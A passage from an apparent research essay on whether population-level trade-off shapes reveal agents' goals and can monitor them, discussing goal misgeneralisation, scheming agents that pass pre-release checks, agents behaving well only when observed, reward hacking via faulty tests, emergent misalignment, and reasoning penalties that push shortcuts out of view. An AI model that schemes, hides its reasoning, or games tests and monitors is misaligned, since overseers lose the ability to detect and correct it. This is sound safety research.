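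The researchers name the task they think each corner represents before they see any returns. They then score every robot on all three rewards. On a real trade-off front, the robots nearest a corner should be the best at its task, and performance should fall with distance from the corner. Scoring needs many episodes. If a robot's return typically varies by 100 points between episodes, an average over five episodes is typically off by about 45 points, and one over 500 episodes by about 4.5. The researchers should also choose the apparent best robot from one set of episodes and score it on another, because the highest score in the first set is usually partly due to luck.

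To look for a robot that is better at everything, researchers can train new ones to maximise

$$s_r(v) = \min_i\,(v_i - r_i),$$

where $r$ lists the returns of an existing robot and $v$ those of the candidate, on a common scale. If the existing robot has returns of (5, 3, 4), a candidate with (6, 4, 3.5) scores −0.5 because it jumps less well. One with (5.2, 3.1, 4.3) scores 0.1 and is better at all three tasks. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) calls a search of this kind a Pareto oracle and proves that if the highest possible score is negative, no policy does at least as well as $r$ on every task. Neural-network training does not guarantee the highest possible score, so an unsuccessful search is only as convincing as the effort put into it.

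If the search finds a better robot, the conclusion depends on whether that robot's traits lie inside the polytope. If they do, the original robots may simply have needed more training. If better robots keep turning up outside, the polytope is not the front.

The last step is to push robots off the front. The researchers add a reward for unusual gaits until a robot is worse at all three tasks, then remove that reward and resume the original training. If the trade-off theory is right, the robot should return to the front. But it might return only because its network has kept traces of the old gait, so other robots should resume training with a new weighting of the tasks. The theory predicts that these robots will move to where robots with that weighting already are. If they were tied to their ancestry, they would stay near their relatives.

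A displaced robot might also fail to return to the front because neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, an effect that Brown and Young discuss. The researchers should therefore train a new robot from scratch on the same weighting. If the new robot reaches the front and the displaced one does not, the old network is a more likely cause of the failure than the trade-off.

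### Fixing the analysis and predicting new robots

Before they train the main population, the researchers need to publish their choice of traits, scaling, number of dimensions, fitting algorithm and rule for counting corners. They also need to publish how well a robot must perform to be included. Hedayatian and colleagues set this threshold at 25 per cent for their four-legged robot only after noticing how many robots were nearly standing still. The choice was sensible, but critics could object to any threshold that researchers choose after seeing the results.

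Sun and Zhang doubt that one plan could suit every kind of data. With robots, the researchers can train a pilot group of 50, explore it freely, publish a plan based on it, and then test the plan on new robots, whereas biologists can rarely obtain a second set of species.

The polytope should also predict new robots better than simpler descriptions do. The comparison should use the probability density that each description assigns to new robots. Squared error would be unfair to a triangle, because a triangle lies in a plane and the best-fitting plane from PCA always fits the original robots at least as well. If robots fill a triangle evenly, a uniform distribution over the triangle gives a new robot on average about 1.6 times the density that a bell curve with the same centre and spread gives it. Over 50 robots, that advantage multiplies to more than ten billion to one. Real robots will be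 unevenly spread, so each model should estimate where they are dense, and the triangle needs slightly blurred edges. If the robots form separate groups, a model made of clusters should predict new robots best.

As a harder test, the researchers could put the three returns on a common positive scale, train 50 more robots on their product, and check whether these robots fall inside the polytope fitted to those trained on weighted sums. The biologists' theorem predicts that they will, because it does not require the score to be a weighted sum. If batches or ancestry had produced the polytope, there would be no reason to expect the new robots to fall inside it.

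### What each position predicts

The theory of weighted rewards needs its own column, because it also assumes competing tasks but does not predict a neat triangle.

| Observation | Biologists' theorem | Weighted-reward theory | Ancestry or batches | Limits of body or measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the main population | Triangle | Clumps or bent edges, often more than three corners | No polytope if starts and batches are independent | Polytope |
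| Robots that only stay upright | Fill the empty regions too | Fill the empty regions too | No prediction | Same polytope |
| Robots nearest a corner | Best at one task | Best at one task at some corners only | Best at nothing in particular | Best at nothing in particular |
| Families from shared starts | Same triangle in each family | Same clumps in each family | Each family at its own corner | Same polytope in each family |
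| Retraining with a new weighting | Moves to the place for that weighting | Moves there, perhaps in jumps | Stays near its relatives | No prediction |

The causes can also combine. For example, each family's robots might fill a triangle whose position is shifted by the gait the family inherited.

### The maze agents as a first case

Brown and Young's public data allow a partial trial of this test without new training. Their 96 agents with two goals and no distractors come in 12 families of eight, and each agent has a preference score for each of 24 objects. The scores are suitable traits because the agents never had to choose between two objects in training. The scoring also treats "reaching nothing" as an option with a score of zero, so an agent that ignores most objects has low scores overall. An analyst should subtract each agent's average score before fitting a polytope, because otherwise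 one corner might just contain the least active agents.

The analyst would then shuffle each trait among the eight agents of a family. As with sibling swap, a high p-value would mean that the 12 first-stage agents could account for the shape. The family tree has only one level at which to shuffle, so the analyst would not have to choose a date, a choice that changed the result for Koçillari and colleagues.

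A low p-value would mean that the second stage of training helped make the shape. But all 12 families had the same eight second goals, so the analyst should also repeat the shuffle within each of the eight groups of 12 agents that share a second goal. If the shape survives that shuffle, it reflects the list of second goals. None of those goals was blue, so only agents from the four families whose first goal was blue could form a blue corner.

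Even a pattern that neither goal explains alone could be a look-alike. In Brown and Young's fitted model, learning to pursue one shape (crosses, pluses or rings) makes an agent value the other two less. If all values start at zero, an agent trained on a red cross ends up valuing crosses at 0.97 and rings at −0.11, while one trained on a red ring values rings at 0.82 and crosses at −0.23. The agents could therefore spread out between cross, plus and ring corners because of how their networks process images, even if one agent could learn to reach all three shapes equally well.

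Researchers would have to test whether an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross reaches each object as quickly as a specialist does, using mazes with a single object. Running 100 mazes for each of the 12 training objects would take 1,200 episodes per agent, compared with the 27,600 that Brown and Young ran. Two-stage agents had twice as much training as one-stage agents, so the fair comparison for the red cross is the agent that trained on it in both stages. Eight of the 96 agents trained on the same goal twice.

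Brown and Young's own additive model can serve as the linear-factor alternative to a trade-off front. The analyst should hold out whole families of agents and test which description better predicts their choices. Holding out single agents would make the test too easy, because their relatives would remain in the data.

The main limitation is the single seed per agent. If the first agent trained on a black ring happened to learn an odd preference, all eight of its descendants could inherit it, and the preference would look like an effect of the black ring. Averaging over many goal sequences reduces this problem for whole colours and shapes, since each colour appears in four families and each shape in three. But a corner may depend on a single family, in which case this averaging doesn't help. If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 within families, averaging it over the 96 agents is about as precise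 as averaging over 21 independent ones, or 13 if the correlation is 0.9.

Using ten seeds for every training sequence would require 120 first-stage runs and 960 second-stage runs. Researchers could then see whether agents with the same goals but different seeds end up at the same corner.

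## Whether the corners would reveal an agent's possible goals

Suppose a population passes every test in the last section. Its agents fill a triangle, those near each corner are the best at one task, and neither ancestry nor the choice of measurements explains the shape. A developer would then know which tasks competed during training. This would not by itself show that the corners are the goals the agents might have, because a goal also governs behaviour in situations that training never included.

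### One agent's weights

Imagine 300 coding agents whose trainers rewarded them, in varying proportions, for following the user's instructions, passing automated tests and finishing quickly. A researcher records how many files each agent opens per task and how many questions it asks the user. The instruction specialists are at (20, 8), the test specialists at (30, 0) and the speed specialists at (5, 0). A new agent that opens 20 files and asks 4 questions has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

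$$0.5\,(20, 8) + 0.3\,(30, 0) + 0.2\,(5, 0) = (20, 4).$$

Twenty possible goals for a coding agent, each present or absent, give over a million combinations. If corners are goals, a triangular front would reduce these to three goals and their weights. The weights could also be used to predict behavior. When a test contradicts the user's instructions, an agent with a higher instruction weight should side with the user more often than one with a lower weight. The weights would need calibrating, because an agent's position also depends on how steeply performance falls with distance from each archetype.

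### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from behaviour the reward that it maximises. A basic difficulty is that any observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards, as Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

A less trivial case is reward shaping. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for states that end the episode, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

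$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a lamp, the episode ends when it does, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be 2 at the start, 5 in the hall and 1 in the garden.

| Route | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, hall, lamp | 0, 10 | 9 | 2.5, 5 | 7 |
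| Start, garden, hall, lamp | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 | −1.1, 3.5, 5 | 6.1 |

Both routes lose exactly 2, the value of $\Phi$ at the start, because shaping takes away on leaving a room whatever it added on entering. The better route therefore stays better. A robot with the shaped reward would act just like one that only wants the lamp, even though the shaped reward seems to describe a robot that likes halls. Shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so this ambiguity doesn't make predictions worse.

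Some ambiguities about an agent's reward affect what it would do if its environment changed. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible given various kinds of data. They call a reward partially identifiable if even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set. Suppose a robot can take a safe option worth 4 or press a button that leads to a lamp or a dark room with equal probability. A robot that values the lamp at 10 and the dark room at 0 will press the button, since the average is 5. A robot with the opposite values will also press it, so this choice doesn't distinguish them. If someone then changes the button so that it always leads to the lamp, the first robot will keep pressing it and the second will take the safe option.

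Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward inferred in one environment can be completely wrong about any action that has different consequences in another. A goal inferred from a corner found in a single environment has the same weakness.

Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by observing agents in more environments, which is easy with simulated agents. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, are enough for agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their choices random.

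In one case, corners do identify rewards. For agents that take a single step under a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ can be rearranged to

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the earlier example with three actions, the first specialist's log-odds against the third action were 0.5 and −1.5, which equal the differences in reward, 2 − 1.5 and 0 − 1.5. But the formula assumes that training has found the best policy, and it recovers the rewards only for situations where the researcher measured the agent.

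### Goals and mistakes

An agent may also pursue its goal badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. With a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. A robot that always runs may want speed and be good at achieving it. It may also have no preference and run regardless, or want to be slow and always choose the worst action for that goal.

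Choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the robot's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the explanation in which its goal is to be slow is about as simple as the one in which its goal is to be fast, because the two differ only in the signs of the reward and the planner. Observing the robot in more environments doesn't help either, since both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

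For the same reason, the difference between these two accounts matters little to a developer. If a goal is whatever an agent's behaviour consistently brings about, both robots have the same goal. Ordinary mistakes are a bigger problem. A coding agent that aims only for speed might open 20 wrong files and look like a mixture of specialists. A developer could tell the difference from its returns, because a competent mixture would do better at some tasks and no worse at the others.

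That check works only for tasks that someone can score. If an agent deletes a user's files in a situation that training never covered, it may have made a mistake or it may not care about the files. More training might fix the first problem but make the second worse. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they cannot get from observation alone. People can judge one another's motives because they share many of these assumptions, but a polytope does not provide them.

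### The coin at the end of the level

Even a competent agent may have learned something other than the task its trainers rewarded. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

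They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. It can also happen when the wrong goal is a means to the right one. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went on collecting keys they had no use for.

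Training on more varied levels reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels reduced it greatly. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents learned to pursue the coin anywhere if it had appeared throughout the rightmost fifth of the training levels.

How much variety is enough depends on the game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a little variety may not be enough. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal fails in 1 per cent of levels, an agent that pursues it loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return can therefore settle on either goal. In two of their three maze games, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until that goal failed in about 10 per cent of levels. In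 the third, failure in about 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent this.

They also tried training with an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal falls far short on levels where that goal and the intended one call for different behaviour, so it sees more of those levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every version of this method taught agents to pursue the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels had it elsewhere. The method is not reliable yet. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

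The most serious difficulty with inferring goals from corners is that corners form where tasks compete, while an agent is most likely to learn the wrong goal where two goals lead to the same behaviour. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the right-hand end of the level do the same things, so they are at the same point in trait space. The front can show that reaching the coin competed with, say, saving energy, but not which of the two goals the agents near that corner have.

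Researchers can separate the two kinds of agent only if they think to measure them in levels where the coin is not at the end. The population may then form one clump of agents that go to the coin and another of agents that go to the end. These clumps correspond to goals, but they are not the ends of a trade-off front, because neither goal reduced the agents' reward in training.

### Goals without a corner

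A polytope fitted to a population of agents can't have a corner for a goal that none of them shows. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives an idea of how rare a goal can be. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in small mazes, varying only the random seed within each experiment. In one experiment, they trained agents to find a yellow line, then offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others the gem.

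Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this difference to how the agents see. A computer image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by detecting either one, and which it uses seems to be luck. Hedayatian and colleagues saw almost no difference in gait between seeds on the task their robots had trained on, but such differences can stay hidden until the situation changes.

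In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If a goal appears once in 512 runs, a population of 210 agents has about a one-in-three chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 1,530 agents. Even then, giving outliers less weight, as Eugster and Leisch recommend for a stable fit, might remove the agent with the rare goal.

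If a goal that worries researchers rarely appears by chance, they can train some agents to have it and see where those agents fall. They can also use a model like Brown and Young's to predict the preferences of agents they haven't trained. But both approaches require someone to name the goal or its ingredients first, and the corners were supposed to reveal those.

### Agents that behave well only while observed

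Suppose one of the coding agents follows instructions only when it believes someone is checking. If researchers measure it only under supervision, its traits will look the same as those of an agent that always follows instructions. The two agents will then be at the same point, and no choice of algorithm or number of corners can separate them.

The researchers could instead measure agents in situations that seem unsupervised, which works if the agents cannot tell they are being tested. They could also use the networks' activations as traits, since two agents that act alike may compute their actions differently. But related networks form clumps whatever their goals, so the researchers would need agents already known to be deceptive to interpret a clump.

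### Lists reached by argument

Other researchers have tried to list an AI's possible goals by reasoning about how training works. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers Agent-3, an imaginary future system that can do the work of a research engineer. He and two colleagues each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in its behaviour. The estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because several kinds can be present at once. The last column of the table suggests where researchers would have to measure agents to tell each kind from the others.

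| Kind of goal | Estimates (per cent) | Situations that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers' written specification says | 25, 5, 40 | Following the text would lower the reward |
| What the developers intended | 15, 30, 40 | The text has consequences nobody wanted |
| A distorted version of either | 70, 40, 50 | A looser reading of a rule, such as one about honesty, earns more |
| Reward itself | 50, 5, 20 | A plainly forbidden action earns a high reward |
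| Things that went along with reward in training, or that help with most goals, such as resources | 50, 80, 50 | These things no longer lead to reward |
| Anything else | 50, 90, 50 | Unknown in advance |

The three forecasters disagree widely, most of all about reward as a goal. There is also a serious argument against each kind of goal. For example, Kokotajlo questions whether training must produce an agent that wants reward. An agent with any other aim would sometimes get less reward, but he argues that such conflicts may be too rare in training to matter, and that most people are not obsessed with whatever reinforces their own behaviour.

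Kokotajlo also distinguishes two ways of combining goals. In a weighted compromise, the agent balances both goals all the time. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and the other in the rest. Only a weighted compromise is the kind of mixture that the triangle represents.

Suppose researchers record how often coding agents exploit faulty tests. One agent, a weighted compromise between never cheating and always cheating, does so in half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. Another, an if-else agent, does so in none of the easy tasks and all of the hard ones. Averaged over equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both score 50 per cent. If the researchers plot the two kinds of task on separate axes, an agent that never cheats is at (0, 0) and one that always cheats is at (100, 100). The weighted compromise is halfway along the line between those points, and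 the if-else agent is far from that line, at (0, 100). Researchers can therefore distinguish the two compromises if the traits they plot are specific enough, but an analyst who equated corners with goals would mistake the if-else agent's corner for a third goal.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) offers a way to derive such lists. It treats an AI's behaviour as the work of many patterns of computation, which gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they produce. To judge a possible motive, one asks whether an AI with that motive would act in ways that cause training to strengthen it. In the simplest version of the model, three kinds of motive do equally well:

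- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking make this whole family plausible.
- Schemers want something that comes later, such as long-term power, and earn reward because they need to be deployed to get it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing graders, that together earn the highest reward.

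A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that all three behave the same way in training but may behave very differently once deployed. Since they share a point in trait space, a front fitted to training behaviour would show the model's three possibilities as one corner. Researchers can therefore distinguish them by reasoning about motives, but not from the geometry of training behaviour.

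Developers' checks before release might not distinguish the three. An agent that wants only reward might fail a check that openly offers reward for harmful behaviour, but a schemer has a reason to pass, because failing could stop its deployment. If researchers plotted training reward against success in such checks, a skilled schemer could score well on both and look like an improvement on the other agents.

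Selection alone does not determine which of several equally successful motives an agent will have, so that also depends on the model's implicit priors. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Scheming may be likely because many different long-term goals lead to it, but it also takes extra reasoning, which training may discourage. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments. Researchers could gather evidence that the model lacks by training many small agents and counting how often each motive appears, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did for preferences between objects. Finding agents at a corner that no listed motive explains would also show that the list is incomplete.

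Such counts might not carry over to agents with a different history. According to its own description, the model would be of little use if each step of training depends heavily on earlier steps, and the maze agents did keep some of their early goals. The AI company Anthropic (2026) describes another way history could matter. In its persona selection model, a language model simulates a character whose traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves. If so, the corners of a population fine-tuned from one language model might be characters that model learned from its training text, and a different starting model might have learned different ones.

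The follow-up post adds that AIs may change their motives after training, by reflecting on them or by picking up ideas from other AIs. A polytope fitted to newly trained agents would have no corner for a goal they adopt later.

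## Whether an agent's position in the shape could be used to monitor it

A developer may be able to notice that an agent has changed without knowing what its goals are. A developer who has already fitted a shape to a population of agents could place one agent in it, recalculate that agent's position as training or use goes on, and raise an alarm if the agent nears an unwanted corner or leaves the shape. This could work even if the corners don't correspond to goals, as long as bad behaviour reliably changes the agent's position.

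### Moving within the shape and moving away from it

The two alarms depend on different numbers. If $x_t$ is the list of an agent's measured traits at time $t$, and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the corners, the developer looks for the point of the shape nearest to the agent:

$$d_t = \min_{\theta} \Big\lVert x_t - \sum_i \theta_i A_i \Big\rVert, \qquad \theta_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \theta_i = 1 .$$

The weights $\theta_i$ of that nearest point give the agent's position within the shape, and $d_t$ is its distance from the shape.

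The coding agents in the last section had two traits, the number of files they open per task and the number of questions they ask. This example adds a third, the number of files they change outside the project they are working on. None of the specialists changes any such files, so the corners are (20, 8, 0) for instructions, (30, 0, 0) for tests and (5, 0, 0) for speed. The table shows one agent at its release and three ways it might later change. For simplicity, one file counts as much as one question.

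| Agent | Traits | Weights (instructions, tests, speed) | Distance from the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | (20, 4, 0) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 |
| Hurries | (10.5, 1.6, 0) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0 |
| Changes other files | (20, 4, 6) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 |
| Asks a lot, reads little | (5, 8, 0) | 0.22, 0, 0.78 | 7.1 |

The hurrying agent has moved towards the speed corner but is still an ordinary mixture, so only an alarm on the weights would detect it. Only an alarm on distance would detect the agent that changes other files, because its weights are the same as at release. In the last row, the weights alone misleadingly suggest an agent close to the speed specialist, which never asks questions, but this agent asks eight per task.

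Neither alarm would show that the agent had become dangerous. The agent might hurry because its users now give it easier tasks. An agent that had learned to find the right file at once could also leave the triangle, since the triangle describes only the agents developers have trained so far. If the developer had not thought to count changes to other files, the third agent would have looked the same as it did at release.

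When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms can also be false. Suppose the developer sets the thresholds so that one normal task in 1,000 triggers an alarm, and that 10 tasks in a million involve misbehaviour. Even if the monitor catches all 10, it will flag about 1,000 normal tasks, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be genuine. That may be good enough for choosing which records a person should read, but not for shutting agents down automatically.

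### The Assistant Axis

The closest working example of such monitoring uses a language model's activations, the values of its internal units as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for where a model's usual character, the helpful assistant, lies among all the characters it can play. They asked three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and pirate. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 replies.

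Lu and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each reply was in character. They then averaged the activations over the in-character replies, which gave one point per role, or two if the model played the role fully in some replies and only partly in others. They applied PCA to these points. In one model, 4 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance between roles, while in another it took 19.

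In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as analyst and reviewer. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. This agreement did not extend to the later components. The third component's correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.56, and Gemma's third component was nearly unrelated to either. A developer could therefore expect the first component to carry over to a similar model, but would have to interpret the others again for each model.

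The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the fully played roles to the model's default character. It lies close to the first component, but Lu and colleagues recommend calculating it directly because another model's first component might be something else.

These points are roles played by one model at a time, not a population of agents that training made different. Lu and colleagues also did not fit a polytope or score the roles on competing tasks, so the components are not evidence of trade-offs. The number of dimensions is low partly because averaging every role over the same questions removes most of the variation due to subject matter.

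The end of the axis does not look like an archetype in the biologists' sense either. The default assistant is at the extreme of the first component but between the extremes on the others. One of the roles most similar to it in all three models is "generalist", and generalists would be in the middle of a Pareto front.

### What drift along the axis predicts

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave their usual character without being asked to. They had other language models play the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

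Lu and colleagues then tested whether position predicts harm. They produced 2,750 opening exchanges, in each of which a model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests. The model's position in the opening reply correlated with how often it then gave harmful answers, at between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that position accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation.

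Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but far from that end, the outcome depended on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A position near the Assistant end is therefore fairly reassuring about this kind of harm, but one far from it is only a reason to look more closely.

The subject of a conversation also affects the measured position. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A monitor with one threshold for all conversations would flag emotional ones far more often than technical ones, so it would need a separate normal range for each subject.

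Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the model, with a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a threshold, capping replaces $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position along the axis. With a threshold of 5, a model at 3 moves back to 5, and a model at 7 stays where it is. Lu and colleagues set the threshold at about the assistant's average position, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

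Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to go along with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time in the three models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When they replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested talking to other people.

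A 60 per cent reduction still leaves many harmful replies. A prompt that had succeeded 80 per cent of the time would still succeed 32 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues tried many thresholds and ranges of layers and reported the best compromise between safety and ability, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller for new prompts. That compromise comes from the only Pareto front in their study, whose points are settings for the cap rather than characters.

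### Narrow training that changes the whole character

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, but not what it has become. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for particular traits. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract the average activations when it is suppressing the trait from the average when it is showing it. Chen and colleagues focused on three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

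Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review this research in *Where is the Mind?* to ask which parts of a language model, if any, could count as a single mind. They point out that persona vectors are not independent, because they are not at right angles and tend to shift together during fine-tuning. This complicates monitoring. If two vectors are 60 degrees apart, a model that moves 2 units along one also appears to move 1 unit along the other.

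Persona vectors help to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave violent, deceptive or anti-human answers to as many as half of their test questions, which had nothing to do with code. A version trained on secure code gave no such answers.

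Follow-up work traced much of this change to a shared direction. Wang and colleagues compared a misaligned model with the original and found that a feature for a toxic character differed most. Adding activation along such a direction makes a model misaligned, and subtracting it suppresses the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and on reckless advice about extreme sports, and both kinds of training shifted the models in highly correlated directions.

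Beckmann and Butlin explain how changing a network's weights can change its position. A common method of fine-tuning can train the network to add the same vector to its activations every time it runs. If that vector points along an existing persona direction, the effect is the same as steering the model along that direction by hand. Training tends to find this solution because adding the vector reduces the error faster than learning only the narrow habit it targets.

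This is the best evidence that position could be useful for monitoring during training. A developer who checked only the model's code would see that it was insecure but could miss the change in the model's character, which tracking the toxic direction could reveal. Because the misaligned models moved along a direction that already existed, the developer would not need to have foreseen which task would cause the shift.

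### Separate regions or a continuous space

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that persona space contains stable regions that a model tends to enter and stay in. Their candidates are the assistant, the evil character, and a character that claims to be conscious, which they call Aura. If they are right, persona space is more like the separate families of gaits that Xu and colleagues found in walking robots than like a continuous front. In that case, a monitor should report which region a model is in rather than describe the model as a mixture of corners.

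There is little evidence for sharp boundaries so far. The evidence cited for the evil region is the agreement between models trained on different kinds of bad advice, and a finding that models are hard to steer back once a conversation has led them there. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, which we would not expect if models were hard to move out of a region. The steady drift they recorded in long conversations is also compatible with a continuous space.

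Two small experiments by Beckmann and Butlin show that earlier positions have some influence. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to talk like Aura and shifted the activations stored for the model's earlier replies by about 15 per cent along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without it. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered the model's average score for resembling Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

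In the other experiment, they capped Qwen's activations only while it was writing. This kept its replies near the Assistant end but hardly changed the readings taken while it processed the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin infer that during those messages the model uses the same axis to represent the user. A monitor that averaged over the whole conversation would therefore combine readings about the user with readings about the model, so it should take readings only during the model's replies.

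What other kinds of readings mean can also depend on the character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in the evil character it is strongly active for phishing. A high reading shows that the current character likes the task, so it should reassure a developer only if they already know which character is active.

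### How much of the activity the space covers

Lu and colleagues found that the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations across 18,777 replies from ordinary chats. They think the rest mostly reflects the replies' content and grammar. The low share is not a serious problem for a monitor that tracks position, since the variation that matters may be a small part of the total.

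Low explained variance is a problem for an alarm based on distance from the space. If the components explain 25 per cent of the variance, the typical distance from the space is about $\sqrt{0.75/0.25} \approx 1.7$ times the typical movement within it. Most of that distance would come from the conversation's topic, so a model with a new and dangerous tendency would be hard to tell apart from one discussing an unusual subject. Distance is more promising when measured on a few well-chosen behavioural traits, as in the example with the coding agents.

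Further training might also move the space itself, which would make old readings meaningless. The evidence for persona space is fairly reassuring. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on replies written by the finished version and found nearly identical components. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that individual neurons already had. But the three models Lu and colleagues studied were not among the most capable, and none used step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not hold for models trained with long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks.

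A shape fitted to behaviour is more likely to become out of date. If the developers of the coding agents add a reward for writing documentation, new agents may fall outside the old triangle for a good reason. Refitting the shape would stop the false alarms. But if some of the new agents also change files outside their projects, the new shape may include that behaviour, and their distance from it may drop to zero. The developers should therefore keep measuring distance from the old shape as well.

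### When training penalises the measure

A measure can also stop being informative once developers train on it, because penalising a bad reading may change the reading without improving the behaviour that causes it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

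That case involved text, and activations might respond differently. Still, a developer who rewarded a model for staying near the Assistant end would run a similar risk, because a normal reading would then be weaker evidence of normal behaviour. Capping avoids this risk because it does not train the network. But the corrected position can never be below the threshold, so it can't serve as an alarm, and the monitor has to use the position from before the correction.

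Developers nevertheless increasingly need monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

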